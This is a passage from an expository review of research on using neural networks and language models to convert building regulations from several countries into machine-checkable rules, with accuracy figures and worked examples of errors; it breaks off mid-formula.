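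The network got 85.9% of the links right on the sentences classed as hardest for a computer to process, which have very complex grammar and meaning. This was only slightly below the roughly 89% it got on easier ones. But the score is calculated word by word, and a rule needs the whole sentence to be right. The labelled sentences averaged about 25 words, so at 87.2% accuracy a typical sentence would contain about three wrong links. Errors tend to cluster, so some sentences have none and others have many.

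One of the bad ones concerns hangars for painting aircraft. The code normally limits a building's floor area, and this provision lifts the limit. Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary divide it into four units:

1. The area of the hangar has no limit.
2. The hangar is no more than one storey above ground.
3. Public ways or yards surround it.
4. Those ways or yards are at least one and a half times as wide as the building is high.

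The fourth unit describes the yards in the third, not the width of the hangar. The network failed to separate the units correctly. A checking program that lost the last unit would allow a hangar of any size in a narrow yard, which is a false pass.

The network also made smaller errors. It did not recognise "path of egress" as a single term, and it split "the clear span of the gypsum concrete" into two units. Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary tested only single sentences, so their work did not cover a condition in one sentence that applies to a requirement in the next. They also left turning the units into a running check for later work.

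The model was a long short-term memory network, which processes a sentence word by word and carries forward information from earlier words. It was built before researchers turned to large language models for this task. Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary suggested next trying transformers, the design behind today's language models. Other researchers were already using a transformer, Google's BERT, on Chinese fire codes.

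### Writing the structure instead of labelling words

A labelling network can only label words already in the sentence. A model that writes text can reorder the parts or supply a word the drafter left out, but it can also write a number the regulation does not contain. Ammar and Emara (2026), in *Parsing Construction Standards into Machine-Processable Format*, used a text-writing model called T5, which Google built to treat every language task as turning one text into another. Other researchers have trained T5 to translate New Zealand's building code into LegalRuleML.

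Ammar and Emara fine-tuned T5 on 1,007 manually annotated sentences from the German standards for insulation and moisture protection, DIN 4108 parts 2, 3 and 4. The model reached an F1 of 92.86% on test data and 88.03% on regulations it had not seen. The lower figure is a better estimate of performance in practice, since a city or ministry would want to use the model on rules outside its training set. The drop of nearly five points is modest, considering that Xue and Zhang had to add rules by hand to cover further chapters.

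The model outputs what Ammar and Emara call structured information requirements, which a checking workflow applies to IFC models through SPARQL queries. SPARQL can express nested conditions, so the result of a check depends on whether the extracted requirement still includes its conditions. The F1 scores do not separate nested sentences from simple ones, so if nested sentences were rare, a model could reach these scores while mishandling most of them.

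### Experts correcting a language model's mark-up

RASE can record the nested exceptions that CODE-ACCORD's labels cannot. Al-Turki, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning with LLMs for Efficient RASE Tagging*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o convert regulations into RASE. The output was in YAML, a plain-text format that shows through indentation which item belongs to which. In a simplified layout, the escape-route clause might come out like this:

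```
applicability: door is on an escape route
requirement: width >= 900 mm
exception:
  applicability:
    - room is sprinklered
    - room holds fewer than 50 people
  requirement: width >= 800 mm
  exception: room is in a hospital
```

The position of the last line matters as much as its words. If the model placed the hospital phrase at the outer level, as a second exception to the 900 mm rule, a hospital door of any width would pass. Every phrase would still be present and correctly labelled, so comparing the words alone would not reveal the error.

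Al-Turki and colleagues looked at both the structure and the meaning of the files, and tried three methods. With few-shot prompting, GPT-4o showed a preliminary ability to interpret the clauses. Fine-tuning on a specialised dataset improved both the structure and the wording. They report that active learning, in which experts give feedback on the model's output and the next round of training incorporates it, refined the accuracy further, and they describe the overall gains as substantial. Correcting a draft should take an expert less effort than labelling a sentence from scratch, which would ease the shortage of training data. However, a plausible draft may also lead the expert to miss a misplaced exception.

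More recently, Nisbet and Cidik (2025) examined RASE's theoretical basis in *Why is RASE a Four Letter Word?*, asking why it has four labels and not more or fewer. Weist and colleagues dropped both RASE's labels and task-specific training. They prompt Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn construction inspection checklists into sets of three items: a target, an action and a criterion. In a sample of 200 checklist tasks, 61% bundled several checks together. One task covered the "proper installation" of a mirror, a paper holder, a towel rack and a shower curtain rod, which makes four checks. The design can represent if-then rules by placing several sets inside a logical wrapper.

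The model must quote the source text that supports each value it extracts. A separate program then checks that the quotation exists and supports the value, and sends back or flags any item that fails. This protects against invented numbers, which are a risk with any model that writes its own output. It does not catch missing conditions, because the model quotes nothing for a phrase it overlooked. Weist and colleagues report 92.5% semantic precision, which also does not count anything the model failed to extract.

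The system's handling of vague words would cause trouble in a building regulation. When a checklist requires something to be "proper" without giving a measure, the system matches the word to the closest property in a fixed vocabulary or, failing that, to the most frequent interpretation. An inspector on site can overrule a poor match, but in an automated check of a regulation, the same step would replace a professional's judgement with a fixed test. The resulting rule would look as definite as one based on a measurement in the text.

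## New Zealand's Building Code in LegalRuleML, by T5 and GPT-3.5

Someone still has to assemble labelled words and marked-up phrases into a rule. In New Zealand, experts had already written complete rules for part of the national building code, so Stefan Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Auckland could train a model to turn a clause directly into a rule. They began with T5 and later tried GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the standard version of ChatGPT at the time. Fuchs went on to work on the code-writing agents mentioned at the start.

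### Six people, six months

New Zealand's Building Code sets out how a building must perform but not how to achieve this. Supporting documents called Acceptable Solutions give the practical detail, and the authority that approves building plans must accept a design that follows them. *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for Automated Compliance Audit* (Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) describes turning 20 of these documents, and two more on calculation and test methods, into rules. Six people, with backgrounds ranging from fire engineering to software, wrote 10,729 rules in six months, covering about 80% of the text that sets requirements.

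A program split long paragraphs into sentences and put them in a spreadsheet. An expert then filled in the conditions, the conclusion and the logical operators, and a colleague reviewed the result. A second program checked for unknown terms and faulty syntax before writing the final file. Tables had a separate template, from which software could generate most of the rules.

When several people translated the same document, their versions differed, so the team picked the ones it preferred and used them as templates. Some everyday words needed more than one definition, such as "under", which means one thing for a structural member and another for a drain under a building. Phrases such as "where practicable" left the decision to human judgement. The work also exposed faults in the documents, including cases where following one Acceptable Solution meant breaking another.

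Dimyadi and colleagues split complicated clauses into several rules to keep each rule simple. When that became cumbersome, they wrote one long rule with many ANDs and ORs instead. In early tests on a building model, only about half of the rules ran without extra human input, mainly because the building model lacked the necessary detail.

### The floor-waste clause

The team wrote its rules in LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS proposed as a format for exchanging legal rules. The format extends the older RuleML with features specific to law. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) explains that a file contains the rules, metadata, and a section that connects the two. LegalRuleML separates definitions from requirements. A requirement has an "if" part with the condition and a "then" part with an obligation, a prohibition or a permission.

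LegalRuleML rules can also be defeasible, which means that their conclusions hold only until another rule overrides them. The invented escape-route clause could become three rules:

1. A door on an escape route must be at least 900 mm wide.
2. If the room has sprinklers and holds fewer than 50 people, 800 mm is enough. This overrides rule 1.
3. If the room is in a hospital, the door must be at least 900 mm wide. This overrides rule 2.

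LegalRuleML files are long, because every term sits inside its own pair of tags. The condition that a building has occupants with disabilities takes ten lines. Fuchs and colleagues therefore trained their models on a compact form that replaces the tags with brackets. One of the clauses concerns a floor waste, which is a drain in the floor of a room such as a bathroom: "The floor waste shall have a minimum diameter of 40 mm." In its compact form, the rule is:

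```
if(exist(floorWaste)),
then(obligation(greaterThanEqual(floorWaste.diameter, 40 mm)))
```

If there is a floor waste, its diameter must be at least 40 mm. The model must infer that "minimum" means "greater than or equal to" and that "shall" creates an obligation.

This is the second version of the compact form. The first still contained a lot of extra syntax. It wrote "40 mm" as `data(baseunit(prefix(milli), kind(metre)), value(40.0))`, and the whole floor-waste rule needed 17 pairs of brackets instead of 5. A program can convert the second version back to the first without loss, so the model doesn't have to write the extra syntax. According to Shi and colleagues, reversible formats like this, combined with a step that parses the rule's hierarchy, raised F1 by up to 6.6% and cut training time by nearly 75%.

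The compact form can express nested clauses too. The escape-route clause might look like this:

```
if(onEscapeRoute(door)),
then(obligation(or(
    greaterThanEqual(door.width, 900 mm),
    and(greaterThanEqual(door.width, 800 mm),
        sprinklered(room),
        lessThan(room.occupants, 50),
        not(inHospital(room))))))
```

The brackets show how the conditions are nested, as the indentation does in GPT-4o's RASE files. If a model closed the "and" bracket one line too early, "not in a hospital" would become a third alternative, and every escape-route door outside a hospital would pass, whatever its width.

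### Training T5 on 545 rules

In *Neural Semantic Parsing of Building Regulations for Compliance Checking*, Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues excluded tables and figures from their first experiments. That left 659 of the 10,729 rules, so most of the rules presumably come from tables. They also dropped rules with obvious mistakes, rare elements or no clause that a program could match to them, which left 606 rules from 419 clauses. They trained on 545 of these and used the other 61 for validation, that is, to compare versions of the model.

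The researchers had so few examples that they tried to add more. One method replaced words in a clause and made the same replacement in its rule, but the extra examples did not improve the score. Training the model on other tasks that turn sentences into formal structures helped a little. The best F1 was 42.18%, compared with 39.54% for the ordinary T5 model of the same size.

Fuchs and colleagues designed the F1 score for this format. It compares the names in the predicted rule with those in the expert's rule and gives partial credit for compound names. If the expert wrote "chimneyWall" and the model wrote "wall", the name gets full precision and half recall. The score also compares how the brackets group the names, but the names count double. A model that wrote `lessThanEqual` instead of `greaterThanEqual` would keep two-thirds of the credit for the name, since "than" and "equal" both match.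 For the floor waste, that error would allow a 30 mm drain and reject a 50 mm one.

Even the highest-scoring prediction, at 71.3%, had two serious errors. Its clause requires reinforced concrete chimneys to comply with the relevant parts of the New Zealand standard NZS 3109 for ordinary grade concrete. The model left out the grade condition, so the rule would also cover chimneys of other grades and could wrongly fail them. It also narrowed the requirement to "clause 2.1" of the standard, which the text does not mention, so a chimney that broke another part of the standard would pass.

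The lowest-scoring prediction, at 6.1%, was for a clause that keeps waste facilities out of places where they would create a health or safety hazard. The model repeated one obligation eight times and invented a reference to an unrelated document. It also listed several conditions without an "or" between them. A program that required all of them would skip any building that met only some, and violations there would go unreported. Fuchs and colleagues considered the translations too poor for full automation but useful as a first draft for an expert.

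They later made the training data more consistent and switched to the second compact form. T5's F1 on the validation clauses reached 68.4%, up from 42%. Because the data and the format both changed, the increase does not show how much each contributed.

### Thirty examples in a prompt

Training a model for this task takes hundreds of expert translations. *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations* (Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could do it with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5, now several generations old, could handle only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which limited the prompt to around 30 clauses with their rules.

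| Method | F1 on validation clauses |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 49.0–55.3% |
| Random examples | 53.5–60.6% |
| Examples picked by hand | up to 57.8% |
| Trained T5, for comparison | 68.4% |
| Examples chosen for each clause by word overlap | 70.3% |
| The same, with a task introduction | 71.1% |
| Choosing among three outputs | 72.0% |

Three examples were enough for GPT-3.5 to write recognisable rules, and with five or more it also stopped at the end of the rule. Further examples had a fairly small effect. Examples the researchers selected for quality and variety did no better than a random selection.

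Choosing examples separately for each clause helped far more. A program searched for translated clauses that shared words or short runs of words with the new clause. It picked the closest match first, then clauses that shared other words with the new clause, so that together the examples covered as much of it as possible. For the floor-waste clause, it might pick one example about floor wastes and another about a minimum diameter. Putting the closest match last, next to the clause to be translated, worked best.

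This result depends on 576 examples that experts had already translated, from which the program chose about 30 for each prompt. A country with no translated regulations would have to use a fixed set of examples, and no fixed set scored above 60.6% without further instructions in the prompt.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores. The examples showed GPT-3.5 how to find the condition, notice the word "shall", identify the property and only then write the rule. This made each example longer, so fewer fitted into the prompt. The best of these runs scored 55.3% and mixed five reasoned examples with 19 ordinary ones. Fuchs and colleagues thought other wordings might work better. GPT-3.5 had to be prompted to reason and had very little room to do it, so the result is weak evidence about current models, which often reason before they answer.

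The highest score came from a second step, in which the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a clause and the rules from their three best runs and had it choose one. This raised F1 from 71.1% to 72.0%. Always picking the highest-scoring rule would have given 75.4%, so the model achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. When one of the three rules came from a good run and the others from weaker ones, the choices averaged 63.4%, well below the good run on its own.

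The exercise was flawed because the examples that taught the model to choose treated the rule with the highest F1 as the right answer. One example offered three rules that all set the same 90-degree limit on a drain's change of direction, with F1 scores of 38.1%, 80.7% and 58.2%. It therefore taught the model to prefer the wording closest to the expert's.

Fuchs and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to write training data for T5. Replacing nearly all the expert translations with GPT-3.5's lowered T5's F1 on the test clauses from 66.4% to 58.3%. Keeping the expert translations and adding 150 from GPT-3.5 did not help, and adding 855, which more than doubled the training set, raised F1 only to 67.6%. Most of the added rules probably contained errors, since GPT-3.5 scored only about 70%.

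The prompting scores are probably a little high as well. The researchers compared their methods on the same validation clauses that they used to report the results, and the best score in such a comparison is usually partly luck. T5 scored two points lower on the test clauses than on the validation clauses.

### A reversed rule and a good one

Individual rules show what an F1 of about 70% can mean. One clause covers gully traps, the outdoor drains that take a building's waste water. Water in the trap seals out sewer gas, and a dish at the top catches the waste water. The clause requires the top of the water seal to be "no more than 600 mm below the top of the gully dish".

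Let *d* be the height of the top of the dish and *s* the height of the top of the seal, both in millimetres. The clause requires

*d* − *s* ≤ 600, or equivalently *s* ≥ *d* − 600.

GPT-3.5's rule required *s* ≤ *d* − 600. With the dish at 1,000 mm, the results are:

| Height of the seal | Distance below the dish | Correct result | GPT-3.5's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 mm | 300 mm | pass | fail |
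| 400 mm | 600 mm | pass | pass |
| 300 mm | 700 mm | fail | pass |

The rule gets every trap wrong unless the distance is exactly 600 mm. GPT-3.5 translated "no more than" as "less than or equal to", which would have been right if the rule had compared the distance with 600 mm. But the rule compared heights, and a seal further below the dish has a lower height, so it needed "greater than or equal to". Fuchs and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to the expert's version, which stored the height of the dish in a variable and did the subtraction inside a piece of text. They suggested a more natural way to write such calculations.

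The reversed rule scored 57.8%. Another clause states that individual floor waste pipes "connected to a floor waste stack need not be vented", a stack being a vertical pipe that collects from several floors. GPT-3.5's rule exempted pipes from venting if they belonged to a floor waste and connected to the stack, while the expert's rule exempted any pipe that was "part of" the stack. GPT-3.5's version scored 37.1%, although Fuchs and colleagues called it a reasonable alternative and it is arguably closer to the text, which describes pipes that join the stack.

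They printed several other examples, and the scores follow the differences in wording more closely than the effect on a check:

| Clause | How GPT-3.5 differed from the expert | F1 | Likely effect on a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access points near soil fixtures | "has" for "include", and a missing "and" | 89.1% | none |
| Vents on water heaters | "vent pipe" for "ventilation pipe" | 79.1% | none, if the software treats the terms as the same |
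| Small chimneys | reversed the order of chimney and document | 73.9% | none |
| Standard for unvented water heaters | left out "valve vented" | 70.6% | may miss heaters recorded under that name |
| Screens on opening windows | one object for a window that opens, not a window with a property | 67.1% | depends on how the building model records windows |
| Gully traps | reversed the comparison | 57.8% | nearly every result wrong |
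| Floor waste pipes | described the connection differently | 37.1% | little or none |

In the first row, the word "has" alone lowered the score by 9.7 points, because the metric also penalizes the parts of the rule that contain it. Any pass mark high enough to reject the gully-trap rule would also reject the floor-waste rule, which was sound. An average F1 of 72% therefore doesn't show how many rules would give the right verdict. Most of the rules could be sound but worded differently, or many could each have one fatal error.

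A second expert might not score very highly either. Shi and colleagues cite Xue and Zhang's finding that experts' versions of the same rule had an average Jaccard distance of about 0.63, which means that roughly 37% of the elements in two versions appeared in both. Scoring a model against a single expert's version treats that person's choices as the only correct ones.

The floor-waste clause grants a permission, like the Norwegian exception for short ramps, so it has to be linked to the rule it relaxes. Neither score covers such links. The GPT-3.5 examples contain none, since the model was given one clause at a time. The researchers also did not separately score clauses with nested conditions or exceptions, so their averages do not show whether those clauses were harder.

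Fuchs and colleagues proposed measuring logical equivalence (whether two rules always agree) and execution accuracy (whether running the rules gives the same results). Running the reversed rule on two traps, with seals at 700 mm and 300 mm, would have exposed the error. Running the rules requires models of buildings with known violations, and few were available. Fuchs's later agent study used this kind of test.

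### An editor for experts

The same group doubted that full automation would become reliable enough for legal use. In *A LegalRuleML Editor with Transformer-Based Autocompletion*, Fuchs, Dimyadi and colleagues (2023) built a program that shows a clause next to its rule. T5 drafts the rule, an expert corrects it, and the corrections can become new training data.

The editor also suggests how to continue a rule while the expert types. The researchers trained T5 for this by cutting each training rule at two random places and having the model write the next part. Given the floor-waste clause and the beginning `if(exist(fl`, it should complete the name "floorWaste". The expert can also look up similar clauses. The editor warns about any term missing from a shared dictionary, such as "brick" in one example.

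A dictionary warning catches an invented term but not a reversed comparison, because "less than or equal to" is in the dictionary. Fuchs and colleagues wrote that learned models often get "and", "or" and "not" wrong and confuse obligations with permissions. If an expert returns to a clause that was in the training data, T5 is heavily biased towards the translation it was trained on, so any error in that translation may survive.

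### The limits of word-by-word training

The obvious next step after 2024 was to fine-tune a larger model. Fuchs and colleagues suggested Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which one graphics card could handle, mainly as a way to teach a model the vocabulary of the rules. More recently, Amor, who also worked on the earlier New Zealand studies, wrote *LLM-based Structured Intermediate Representation for building regulation encoding* with Wu (not the Wu who developed I-SNACC), Malik and Roop. Shi and colleagues report that this paper found a difficulty for that plan, a mismatch between standard cross-entropy training and the consistent structure and logic that a rule needs.

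The mismatch comes from how cross-entropy works. The training program goes through the expert's rule one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it adds a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Training adjusts the model to reduce the rule's total penalty.

Suppose a model gives "greater" and "less" a probability of 0.5 each at the start of the gully-trap comparison. The penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. An even split between "include" and "has" in the rule about access points brings the same penalty, although that choice makes no difference to a check, while choosing between "greater" and "less" determines whether the gully-trap rule works at all. A misplaced bracket in the escape-route rule could also add very little to the penalty, since it involves only a token or two.

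More training data still helps, because a model that predicts every token correctly also gets the logic right. Until it does, training penalizes it as much for missing an expert's choice of synonym as for reversing a comparison. The 2024 results therefore seem less likely to come from a shortage of examples alone. The F1 score has the same weakness as the training method, so a better test would need to come with a better training target. Shi and colleagues drew that conclusion for Singapore's codes and added a second stage of training that rewards the model for the rule as a whole.

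## Chinese design codes, sorted by clause type and matched to functions

In the New Zealand experiments, GPT-3.5 had to write each rule in one go. Two teams led from Tsinghua University in Beijing gave the language model less to do. In one project, a separate program rates how complicated a clause is before GPT-4 processes it. In the other, researchers wrote a library of calculations, such as the distance between two exits, and the model only chooses the ones a clause needs.

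### One, two or three layers

Chen and colleagues, who named nested clauses and conditional statements as a weakness of language models, worked on China's residential design code, GB 50096-2011. They sort clauses by the number of "layers" of information:

- One layer: a living room needs at least 10 m² of floor area.
- Two layers: an apartment with at least one balcony needs at least 8 m² of balcony.
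- Three layers: an apartment with a bedroom, living room, dining room and balcony needs at least 250 lux of light in the living room.

A neural network classifies each clause, and a program adds a worked example of that class to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 fills in four fields: object, property, condition and value. Here, "condition" means a comparison or a test of whether something exists, not the circumstances in which the rule applies. A final program turns the fields into a SPARQL query and runs it on an ontology that contains the design code's vocabulary and the rooms from the building model.

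One two-layer clause requires a total area of at least 30 m² for an apartment with a bedroom, living room, kitchen and bathroom. It needs two sets of fields, which might look like this:

| Object | Property | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| apartment | has a bedroom, living room, kitchen and bathroom | exists | true |
| apartment | total area | ≥ | 30 m² |

The first row gives the condition for applying the rule, and the second gives the requirement. The fields do not mark this difference, so the program that writes the query has to distinguish the two rows. Another clause sets a minimum of 22 m² for apartments with a combined living room and bedroom, so a 25 m² apartment of that kind complies. It would wrongly fail if GPT-4 dropped the first row of the 30 m² rule, because the 30 m² minimum would then apply to every apartment. It would also fail if the query treated that row as a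 requirement, because the apartment has no separate living room.

Chen and colleagues compared four classifiers on 300 clauses, 100 from each class. TextCNN processes short runs of words, and LSTM (long short-term memory) is the design that Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary used.

| F1 for sorting clauses | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 99.5% | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 85.0% | 88.6% |
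| BERT | 95.4% | 88.2% | 92.5% |
| All three combined | 99.5% | 95.1% | 95.4% |

The combined classifier put 290 of the 300 clauses in the right class. However, the researchers had enlarged their data by swapping in synonyms and rearranging sentences. If reworded copies of the same clause ended up in both the training and the test data, the scores would be inflated, and the researchers do not mention preventing this. The boundary between two and three layers is also unclear, because the article gives almost the same 30 m² clause as an example of each. The query it describes for the three-layer version looks up kitchens, so the researchers probably meant a clause about kitchen size.

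These scores measure only the sorting. Chen and colleagues write that sorting clauses first makes GPT-4's extraction more accurate, but they publish no extraction scores. They also did not measure how many violations the full system finds. They tried it on a nine-storey apartment building they had modelled themselves, because real building models are confidential. The query for the 22 m² clause returned the apartments that were too small and the floors they were on.

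Chen and colleagues did not measure nested clauses separately either. A layer is an extra object or condition, and all the conditions in a three-layer clause must be true at once. No class covers exceptions. Like CODE-ACCORD's labels, the four fields cannot express the hospital phrase in the escape-route clause. The case study covered only floor areas. For clauses such as one about placing the kitchen near the apartment's entrance, the researchers suggest adding expert knowledge.

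### Grammar first, then vocabulary

The second Tsinghua team, in civil engineering, had already tried to represent complex clauses without a large language model. *LLM-FuncMapper* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues that used BERT to label the words in a clause and then a context-free grammar to join them into a tree.

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building larger units out of smaller ones. For example, one rule might combine two conditions joined by "and" into a single condition. The same rule can then apply to the result, so a short list can cover any depth of nesting. Parsing a sentence with the grammar produces a tree that shows which condition belongs to which requirement. But someone has to write the grammar, and a sentence that fits none of its rules produces no usable tree.

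A correct tree can still fail if its words don't match those in the building model. A regulation may use "stairwell" where the designer has entered "staircase". In 2022, Zheng and colleagues worked on this matching, known as semantic alignment. Shi and colleagues report that the method reached 90.1% accuracy and made interpretation five times faster. If each term independently had a 90.1% chance of a correct match, all three terms in a three-term clause would match correctly about 73% of the time.

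### Sixty-six functions

Some clauses depend on information that neither the text nor the building model states, and grammar and vocabulary do not help with these. Zheng and colleagues give an example from a Chinese code, "Adjacent nursing units in hospitals shall be separated by fire partition walls". The walls must resist fire for at least two hours. The sentence is short and has no exceptions, but a program has to work out from the geometry which units are adjacent and where the wall between them is.

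The team's solution was a library of 66 functions, small programs that each answer one question about a building. They built it from three chapters of the Chinese fire code, GB 50016-2014:

1. They split 451 clauses into 679 shorter ones, each with a single requirement, and wrote out the tables as another 1,048.
2. They removed 235 clauses that a program could not check alone, namely definitions, clauses with vague words such as "near", and clauses that refer to other standards. This left 1,492.
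3. They parsed the clauses with the grammar-based tool and set aside every phrase that matched an IFC object.
4. Experts turned the remaining phrases into functions.

Five of the functions read data already stored in the building model. For example, `getProperty(element a, type b)` could return a wall's fire rating. The other 61 derive new information, such as the fire-safety distance between two buildings. Functions that only read data are the most common type, at 46% of all uses, but they are enough by themselves for only 7.77% of the clauses.

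Zheng and colleagues conclude that the library can express almost 100% of the clauses that a computer can process. Those 1,492 clauses are 86% of the 1,727 they had after splitting. The researchers drew the functions from the same clauses, so the result shows how thorough the experts were rather than how well the library would suit another code. They expect rules on earthquakes or energy to need more functions.

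Zheng and colleagues use the hospital clause to explain the problem and do not turn it into code. With functions from their library, it could look like this:

```
for each hospital                           getProperty(building)
  for each pair of nursing units in it      hasSpace(building, space)
    for each wall next to both units        isAdjacent(space, element)
      require a rating of at least 2 h      getProperty(element)
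```

Without `isAdjacent`, the rule would apply to every wall in the hospital, and a light partition between two store rooms would fail. The version above has a worse fault, because it falsely passes a design that the clause forbids. If two units have no wall between them, the program finds no wall to test and reports no violation. A correct rule also has to check that a wall closes off the whole boundary. All four functions are the right ones, but the rule combines them incorrectly.

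### Choosing the functions

The prompt in *LLM-FuncMapper* contains the task, the function library, worked examples and the clause, and asks for no more than five functions. The examples include the reasoning. For instance, in a limit on the "maximum area" of a fire compartment, "area" indicates the type of function and "fire compartment" indicates a space, so the answer is the function that returns a space's floor area.

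Zheng and colleagues tried the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT sometimes repeated the first functions in the library, and GPT-4 sometimes replied that it had too little information. Claude did best, so they used it for the full test on 410 clauses. They scored each clause by the share of its required functions that appeared among the five suggestions. A suggestion counts only if its inputs are also right, so `getProperty(space)` is wrong where the clause needs `getProperty(building)`.

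Claude found 43.98% of the functions when the prompt contained the whole library. The researchers then added a crude keyword filter that removes groups of functions a clause seems not to need. For example, if a clause has no word such as "length" or "height", the filter removes the geometry functions from the prompt. The filter raised the score to 52.60%, but it also wrongly removed the distance functions from about 7 of the 90 clauses that needed them. The comparison tests sorting before prompting, which Chen and colleagues recommend without giving figures.

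One of the test clauses applies to buildings of fire resistance Class 3. The walls of their stairwells, front rooms and lift shafts must be non-combustible and resist fire for at least 1.5 hours. It needs four functions:

| Function | Purpose | Whole library | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `getProperty(building)` | is the building Class 3? | missed | missed |
| `hasSpace(building, space)` | which stairwells, front rooms and lift shafts does it have? | missed | missed |
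| `hasElement(space, element)` | which walls do they have? | missed | found |
| `getProperty(element)` | are the walls non-combustible, and how long do they resist fire? | found | found |

The filter doubled the number of correct suggestions, but neither attempt included the function for the rule's condition. Without that function, the rule would apply the 1.5-hour limit to buildings of every class.

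*Translating regulatory clauses into executable codes for building design checking*, the 2026 journal version, also covers composing the chosen functions into code. Shi and colleagues report that, with a few examples in the prompt, the method now finds 81.55% of the relevant functions in its top five suggestions, up from 52.60%. It outperforms a BERT model that they fine-tuned on labelled clauses. Better language models may account for much of the rise, since the choice of model mattered a lot in the early tests.

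Even at a score of 81.55%, many clauses would be missing at least one function they need. If the model found each function independently of the others, it would find all four for about 44% of the clauses that need four, compared with 8% at the earlier score. The true shares are probably higher, since misses tend to cluster in difficult clauses. A clause that needs six functions cannot get a full score from five suggestions.

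A list of functions also has no structure, so a model that suggested every function the escape-route clause needs would score 100%, whether or not it understood the hospital phrase. The 81.55% is therefore weak evidence of how well models handle nested clauses.

Zheng and colleagues also ran two rules on a model of a real two-storey factory of 6,920 m². The first requires at least two safety exits in each fire protection zone. Claude suggested two of the three functions needed to check it. The finished code contains the third, so someone must have added it. The check found a zone with fewer than two exits and gave its identifier. The second rule requires at least 5 m between the two nearest exits in a zone. Claude suggested three of the four functions needed. The measured distance was 86.3 m, so the factory passed this check.

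Both rules depend on the designer having marked the exit doors in the building model. If one is unmarked, the first rule could wrongly fail the zone, and the second could miss two exits that are too close together.

### Writing every calculation from scratch

A library limits what the model can get wrong, because people write and test each calculation once. In *ARCEAK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had the model write all the code. (The first author is a different Chen from the one who sorted the residential clauses.) They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn the Chinese design code for fire alarm systems, GB 50116-2013, into C# checks for Revit, a widely used building design program.

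ARCEAK first uses GPT-3.5 to extract information from a clause. The model lists the objects that the clause mentions, sorts them into buildings, systems, components and zones, and describes each requirement by its object, attribute, conditions, comparison and value. In the second stage, the model turns this into code. It writes an outline that includes every check, fills in the missing functions, and uses any error messages to correct the code.

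For listing and sorting objects, F1 rose from 2.7% with a plain prompt to 66.9% when the prompt explained the four types and gave examples. Much of that gap probably arose because the scoring required the right type and the plain prompt did not define the types. Requirements were harder. GPT-3.5 found 84.4% of them, but only 36.5% of those it extracted had all the necessary parts, such as conditions, so the code-writing stage often started from an incomplete description.

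Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the code on 20 models of single rooms, some of which broke the rules. "Compiles" means the code produced no errors when Revit's software prepared it to run. "Sound logic" means it had no mistakes such as a wrong comparison. "Passes" means it gave the right result on the test model.

| | Compiles | Sound logic | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no example | 5% | 2% | 0% |
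| GPT-4, no example | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 63% | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-4, one example | 58% | 24% | 10% |

At best, one check in ten worked. The researchers call the code "fairly comprehensive and accurate", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Another of their measures reached 100%, but it only recorded whether the outline mentioned every requirement in the clause. Of the GPT-4 checks that compiled, only about one in six passed. GPT-3.5's code compiled more often, partly because it skipped the difficult steps. For example, it assumed the user had already stored the number of detectors in a room, so it had no errors but also nothing to check. Today's models write much better code than either.

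Most of the successes were on simple clauses. The pass rate fell when a check needed geometry, such as the distance from a detector to the centreline of a wall. GPT-4 attempted these calculations but could miss special cases. For instance, it might count a detector's own floor as an obstruction. A tested function for measuring distances would prevent such errors.

Clause 6.2.2 of the fire alarm code has more than 1,000 words and more than ten variables that affect the result. Its value ranges are nested, meaning that the right range for one quantity depends on the range that another falls into, so a single wrong boundary can give a room the wrong limit. Without information extracted from the clause, the models wrote one simple test and ignored the differences between types of detector. With it, their code treated the types separately, but even GPT-4 could leave out part of the logic. Chen,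 Wu and colleagues describe this as a case study and give no separate pass rate for nested clauses.

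## Singapore's codes, by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and few-shot prompting

A team at the National University of Singapore had hundreds of worked examples, because a real rule interpretation project had already produced Python scripts for clauses from the country's codes of practice. The GPT models that wrote the fire alarm checks had at most one. The team includes Wawan Solihin, who sorted rules into four classes with Eastman.

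Singapore has a use for such scripts because its government is preparing a tool to test the building models that designers submit for approval. According to CORENET X's *Model Checker*, the tool will check whether the file is valid IFC, whether the model follows the national modelling standards, and whether the design meets selected regulatory requirements. Someone has to write a rule for each regulatory requirement the tool checks.

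### BuildThemis

In *Fine-tuning a large language model for automated code compliance of building regulations*, Shi, Solihin and Yeoh (2025) trained a drafting tool called BuildThemis on the scripts. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 656 pairs of clause and script, and kept 79 pairs for testing. To save computing power, they used QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters, stores them with less precision, and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

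About 59% of the training clauses were quantitative, with explicit numbers, and the rest were qualitative, such as a requirement that a space "shall be ventilated". Jiansong Zhang's patterns had no slot for such a requirement. The Singapore scripts cover it because a person had already decided what counts as ventilated, and the model can learn that interpretation.

When BuildThemis drafts a new script, a program first searches the training scripts for the most similar code and adds it to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

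The researchers scored each draft against the existing script with CodeBERTScore. A language model called CodeBERT turns every token of both scripts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the draft and its closest match in the reference script. Recall is the same average taken from the reference script's side. The researchers combined the two as F3, which favours recall:

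F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

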